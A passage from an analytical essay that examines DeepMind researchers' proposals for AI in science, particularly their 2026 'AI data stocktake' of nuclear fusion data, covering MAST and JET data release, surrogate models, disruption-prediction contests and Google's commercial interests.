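- Study how scientists actually use AI, and experiment with new kinds of research institution.

The last proposal fits poorly with the replies on risk. Among other things, the authors wanted researchers to find out how far AI was "actually benefiting or harming" creativity, reliability and the environment. They were right to ask, but asking means that their confident replies about these areas were forecasts. Griffin also presented the essay's argument and recommendations in the online BuzzRobot talk, which had 135 sign-ups.

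In 2024 the authors wrote that no country had a comprehensive strategy for AI in science. That was out of date about a year later. In November 2025 the British government published its AI for Science Strategy, which covers data, computing power and skills. The same month, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the US Department of Energy is to bring together supercomputers, scientific data and AI models on one platform. The department also had to list at least 20 scientific challenges of national importance. The list resembles the Hilbert proposal, except that officials draw it up and national priorities take the place of a global fund. The essay may not have influenced either government, since the Royal Society and the US National Academies had already taken up the subject.

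### Google's interest in the argument

Griffin and his co-authors acknowledged that they were writing from inside a private laboratory. The obvious objection is that their employer gains if governments pay for data, training and computing power that make its products more useful. That doesn't refute their argument, but Google's later use of the argument shows where the company's interests may differ from those of science.

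Google's *A Policy Framework for Building the Future of Science with AI* (2025) builds on the essay and shares several of its ideas, including public challenges, open research data and AI courses for scientists. It also recommends that governments treat training AI models on copyrighted material as fair use, or exempt it from copyright in other ways. It calls for privacy laws that focus on a model's harmful outputs rather than the data that goes into it, and for fewer barriers to moving data across borders. The essay included none of these requests, though it criticised restrictive licences on biodiversity data. In *AI and the future of scientific leadership*, Google executives Walker and Manyika presented the full set of proposals to politicians on their way to the AI summit in Paris.

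The scientific claims also grew. Griffin and colleagues wrote that DeepMind's model had predicted 2.2 million crystals, of which 380,000 were candidates for new materials. Three months later, Google wrote that the model had "successfully discovered" 2.2 million crystals, equivalent to nearly 800 years of research. Kohli, whose team built the model, repeated the 800-year estimate in 2026 but said that laboratories still had to make and test the most promising materials.

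DeepMind's position may also explain why the essay's five risks don't include scientists coming to depend on a few companies for their instruments. The essay mentions that DeepMind weighs commercial goals when it decides how to release a model, but it doesn't discuss what happens to researchers if those goals change. A university that builds its research around a company's model has to accept the company's prices and conditions, and a government that follows the essay's advice would need a plan for that.

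## Surveys of scientific data, tested on nuclear fusion

AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, but most disciplines have no comparable dataset. In *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes* (April 2026), Griffin and colleagues argued that this will hold back AI in science. They proposed surveying science one field at a time to find out which data AI needs and which projects could supply it.

Griffin and colleagues call such a survey an AI data stocktake. A small team interviews leading experts in a field, lists the main uses of AI there and identifies the data problems that hinder them. The team then names projects that governments, companies or philanthropists could fund and carry out within one to two years. Some problems, such as a shortage of engineers, take longer to fix, so the team should record them but concentrate on the quicker projects. Griffin and colleagues knew of other attempts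 to map gaps in data, but none that gave funders a short, readable list of projects.

The idea began in the 2024 proposal for "data observatories". Griffin and colleagues wanted these to have long-term funding, run stocktakes, plan new databases and draw up wish lists. They already mentioned unreleased fusion data as an example. The 2026 version needs no new institution, and three people could try it out themselves. But it drops a useful part of the original plan, which was for governments to make particular organisations accountable for acting on the results. The 2026 essay lists bodies that could lead the projects but doesn't assign any project to one of them.

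### Fusion in brief

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. UKAEA's *UK Atomic Energy Authority strategy 2026 to 2030* (2026) describes a reaction in which deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, fuse into helium and a neutron. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be extremely hot. At these temperatures it becomes a plasma, in which electrons have separated from their atoms. In magnetic confinement, powerful magnets hold the plasma away from the walls of the machine, which is usually a ring-shaped chamber called a tokamak.

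The Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak at Culham in Oxfordshire, ran from 1983 to 2023. It reached over 150 million degrees Celsius and set a world record for fusion energy shortly before it closed. UKAEA also ran a smaller tokamak at Culham, MAST, which it has since rebuilt as MAST Upgrade. Britain hopes to follow these with STEP, a prototype power plant planned for the early 2040s.

### Four uses of AI, and how to train a surrogate

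From their 25 interviews, Griffin and colleagues identified four main uses of AI in fusion:

- making simulations faster and more useful
- designing experiments, predicting when a plasma will become unstable, and controlling the reactor
- cleaning up noisy sensor data and estimating what the sensors missed
- finding materials for reactor walls and predicting when parts will need maintenance

The first use depends on surrogate models, which reproduce a slow simulation's results at a fraction of the time and cost. An accurate plasma simulation has to follow both the tiny, fast movements of electrons and the slower changes of the whole plasma, which can take weeks on a supercomputer. To build a surrogate, researchers:

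1. Choose a simulation code, the inputs to vary (such as the currents in the magnets) and a range for each input.
2. Run the code many times with different inputs, and save the inputs and results of each run.
3. Train a neural network to predict the results from the inputs. If the code turns inputs *x* into a result *f(x)*, training looks for a network *g* that makes the average of (*g(x)* − *f(x)*)² as small as possible.
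4. Test the network on runs that it didn't see in training.

*Real-time Tokamak Equilibrium Reconstruction Under Limited Experimental Data via Physics-Grounded Synthetic Pre-training* (2026) uses a similar method on MAST. The researchers used a program that calculates the magnetic field around a plasma. They varied the coil currents and the terms for the plasma's pressure and current, but kept the machine's geometry fixed. They also had 213,924 snapshots of real plasmas, and kept those from the last experimental campaign for the final test. This is sensible because a model meant to help with new experiments should be tested on data from after its training period.

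Physicists have been running fusion simulations for decades, but few of those runs are suitable for training. A physicist normally runs a simulation to answer one narrow question, so the inputs cover a small part of the range, and a surrogate is unreliable outside the range it was trained on. Most codes also have "free parameters", settings that the user chooses partly by intuition, which makes runs from different people harder to combine.

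Starting from scratch is slow. If one run takes a week, a thousand consecutive runs take 19 years, so researchers need codes that can do many runs in parallel.

### Why the data is hard to use

Fusion experiments produce too much raw data, and too little of it has been checked. Researchers often rely on a few hundred or a few thousand well-validated "shots" (individual runs of a reactor). Each shot is expensive, so physicists prefer experiments that are likely to work, and much of the data covers similar conditions. Laboratories also define and store their measurements differently, which makes it hard to train one model on data from several machines. A shared standard called IMAS addresses this, but it is still new.

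Simulation data has the gaps described above, and there is no obvious place to store such large datasets. The experts also described "dark data", knowledge that never reaches a structured dataset, such as logbook notes or a code's undocumented quirks. A note about a broken sensor could stop a model from treating a meaningless signal as a discovery. Language models can already search some of these notes, but poor labelling and intellectual property rights limit what they can find.

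Griffin and colleagues traced these problems to three "debts". The technical debt arose because laboratories had to get complicated machines working and neglected their data systems. The bureaucratic debt consists of shared ownership, long embargoes and inconsistent rules. UK Research and Innovation, for example, paid for MAST and has strong open-data requirements, while the energy department pays for MAST Upgrade and doesn't have the same policies. The human and cultural debt includes a shortage of software engineers and scientists' fear that others will misuse unchecked data or criticise them for releasing it.

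"Debt" is a slightly misleading word for the second of these, because it can't be settled just by spending money on engineers. Only the owners of the data and the officials who write the rules can decide who may use the data.

### Eight projects

| Project | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Open more MAST data | Add data from MAST Upgrade to the existing open collection, make it easier to use, and fund at least five data engineers for two years |
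| Release JET data | Publish at least 30% of JET's experimental data by 2028 |
| Hold a disruption contest | Compare how well AI models predict sudden losses of plasma control in new experiments |
| Label data with AI | Extend UKAEA's labelling platform to other facilities and train models to do more of the work |
| Modernise simulation codes | Improve their documentation, adapt them to modern chips and parallel runs, then publish and maintain them |
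| Build better surrogates | Pay small teams of engineers and physicists to make well-documented models of the most expensive simulations, and release the training data |
| Preserve expert knowledge | Have experts watch and correct an AI agent as it runs a simulation code, and turn the lessons into written guides |
| Create Fusion-Bench | Have experts design a test of how well language models understand fusion |

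An official could start on the first project immediately by clarifying that open-data policies apply to MAST Upgrade. The machine's latest series of experiments, which ran through 2025 and 2026, produced more than 1,100 shots, according to UKAEA. However, the essay doesn't rank the eight projects or estimate their costs, so a funder who can afford only two gets little help choosing.

### The data from JET

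One of the experts called JET's data a "stranded asset". *Fusion data across the data lifecycle* (Farmer, 2023) put the total at over a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. The raw data is in an old proprietary format that varies by source. Most of it is unvalidated, and it is generally closed to commercial users.

Griffin and colleagues expected getting permission from every institution involved to be much harder than deciding which data to release. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear research community, funded JET. EUROfusion, a network of European laboratories, managed the science, and UKAEA ran the machine. All of them may have to agree to a release, so the project is a doubtful fit for a method meant to produce results within two years.

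The 30% target is also vague. It could mean 30% of shots, measurements or gigabytes, and the essay doesn't specify whether to publish only validated data on notable discoveries or also raw records of normal operation. A laboratory could meet the target by releasing whatever is easiest and still leave out what researchers need most.

Some of the experts doubted that old data was worth the effort and preferred to make future experiments ready for AI. That is a reasonable objection to releasing all the data, but a weaker one for JET's most unusual experiments. JET was the first machine to run on an equal mixture of deuterium and tritium, which future power plants will need, and nobody can repeat those experiments there now. It would make sense to release their data first and disregard the percentage.

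When UKAEA announced the essay, it accepted that much of its data was raw, unvalidated or closed to companies, and called for collaboration to fix this, but did not promise to release any data. In the business plan it published in July, UKAEA (2026) mentions an "emerging Fusion Data Commons" to attract international users, but discusses JET only in connection with dismantling the machine and reusing its site and equipment. In August, UKAEA's open data portal had a section for MAST but none for JET.

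UKAEA staff had considered the idea before DeepMind's essay, so the obstacle is unlikely to be that nobody there had thought of it. *An Open Data Service for Supporting Research in Machine Learning*, a 2025 paper by Jackson, Khan and colleagues, proposed a single service for data from MAST, MAST Upgrade and JET.

### A contest to predict disruptions

A disruption is a sudden loss of control over the plasma that ends the experiment and can damage the machine. AI models can already identify past disruptions with high accuracy. It is much harder to predict new ones on more powerful machines early enough for operators to prevent them.

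Griffin and colleagues therefore want contestants to predict disruptions in experiments that haven't happened yet, perhaps including shots on MAST Upgrade designed to produce difficult cases. Smaller contests would test whether models can cope with damaged sensors, work on different reactors, give enough warning and help explain why disruptions occur. Using future experiments is a good design because nobody can tune a model to results that don't exist yet, but it requires time on an expensive machine, which a contest on old data doesn't.

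Several related tests exist, but none is the proposed contest. *TokaMark* (2026), published two months before the essay, sets 14 tasks using old MAST data. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) uses those tasks and 11,573 open MAST shots to examine what happens when sensors fail.

In *The Fusion Equilibrium Challenge*, Nakkina, Waller and colleagues (2026) came closer to the essay's aim of combining machines. They released about 11,000 shots from MAST and DIII-D, an American tokamak, and asked contestants to work out the shape of the magnetic field without magnetic sensors, which may not survive long in a power plant. In their pilot, a simple attempt to transfer a model from DIII-D to MAST reduced its score from 0.83 to 0.10, where 1 is a perfect match. This suggests that a contest on a single reactor could easily reward a model that would work poorly on another.

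### Where the experts disagreed

The essay ends with six debates among the experts, including one over old data. Griffin and colleagues present them mostly as questions of emphasis, but some are serious objections to the projects.

The most serious objection to the proposal comes from experts who favour engineering over perfect scientific understanding and wondered whether AI could learn to run the machines from noisy, imperfect data. If so, much of the money for checking and labelling data would be wasted. Researchers could test this by training the same model on raw and cleaned versions of the MAST data and comparing its predictions on later shots. The essay includes no such comparison, so the value of cleaner data remains a plausible assumption.

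Experts also disagreed about whether Britain should license some of its data to companies to pay for the processing, and whether local start-ups should pay less. Fees could fund the engineers the projects need, but could also hold back the British fusion industry the data is supposed to help. The same tension appears in UKAEA's business plan, which encourages partners to share datasets "while protecting UK knowledge assets".

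Another dispute was over whether to improve uses of AI that already work or try riskier ideas, such as a general "foundation model" for fusion. Most of the eight projects take the first approach. This seems right for a two-year programme, and cleaner data from several machines would help a foundation model anyway.

The remaining two debates are about national strategy. The experts differed on whether Britain should rejoin ITER, the international reactor project it left after Brexit, or concentrate on domestic work and a few partners. They also differed on whether to invest more in alternatives to magnetic confinement, such as laser fusion. Magnetic machines suit AI better because they produce much more data and have fewer links to the security establishment. This favours starting a data survey with them, but suitability for AI is a weak reason to choose them for a power plant.

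### Work by other fusion bodies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is working on how to combine data from different machines. Gahle and Barbarino (2026), in *The IAEA Fusion Data Lake Project*, describe a central catalogue that lets users search the records of many laboratories without the data having to move. The project began with MAST and was adding machines in Japan and the United States, with one in China to follow. The catalogue will make data easier to find, but each owner will still decide whether to make its data public, limit it to certain users or approve every user individually.

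In September 2026, UKAEA and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory agreed to explore linking their supercomputers, according to UKAEA's *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026). Researchers would train the same AI models on results from MAST Upgrade and a similar American machine. The plan fits the essay's advice to work with the United States and use data from several reactors. But the agreement is a declaration of intent between two laboratories and includes no promise of open data.

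None of the eight projects appears to have been adopted in full by early December 2026. Eight months is a short time for public funders, so this is weak evidence about the quality of the ideas. Money isn't the only obstacle, since the government has allocated £125 million to AI and computing at Culham and five data engineers would cost a tiny fraction of that.

### One field and 25 interviews

Griffin and colleagues chose fusion partly because it was an easy place to start. The research community is small and centralised, and the MAST collection and the IMAS standard already existed. They acknowledged that genomics, weather forecasting and food security are quite different. In a field with thousands of laboratories, 25 interviews might miss most of the problems.

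Interviews can uncover broken codes and uncooperative owners, which rarely appear in published papers, but they are less reliable for deciding what to fund because experts tend to value their own projects. The essay thanks Nathan Cummings and Stanislas Pamela, who co-wrote the proposal for UKAEA's data service, and Matteo Barbarino, who co-wrote the paper on the IAEA's catalogue, among others, for interviews, comments or other support. Their knowledge was useful, but their involvement means that interest from UKAEA and the IAEA does not independently confirm the essay's findings.

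DeepMind itself could benefit from the essay's proposals. Its fusion team, which the essay discloses is working on magnetic confinement, would benefit from more open data. Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, reported that the company's agreement with Britain also covered fusion. Griffin and colleagues want simulation codes to run on modern chips, including Google-designed TPUs, and a fusion test for language models would help companies that sell such models. Competitors and public laboratories could also use most of the results, provided the data and codes are really open.

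The authors hoped to support stocktakes in other fields, but no second one seems to have appeared. The nearest successor is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, DeepMind and academic researchers, whose authors thank Griffin for his help. It examines how scientists use AI, drawing on 15 million interactions with Gemini, more than 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of over 600 scientists, but doesn't list missing datasets to fund.

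It found that scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, because AI had sped up some stages of research more than others. This matters for fusion because most fusion researchers run their experiments at only about ten leading facilities. Better data could help them choose which experiments to run, but they would still have to wait for a machine.
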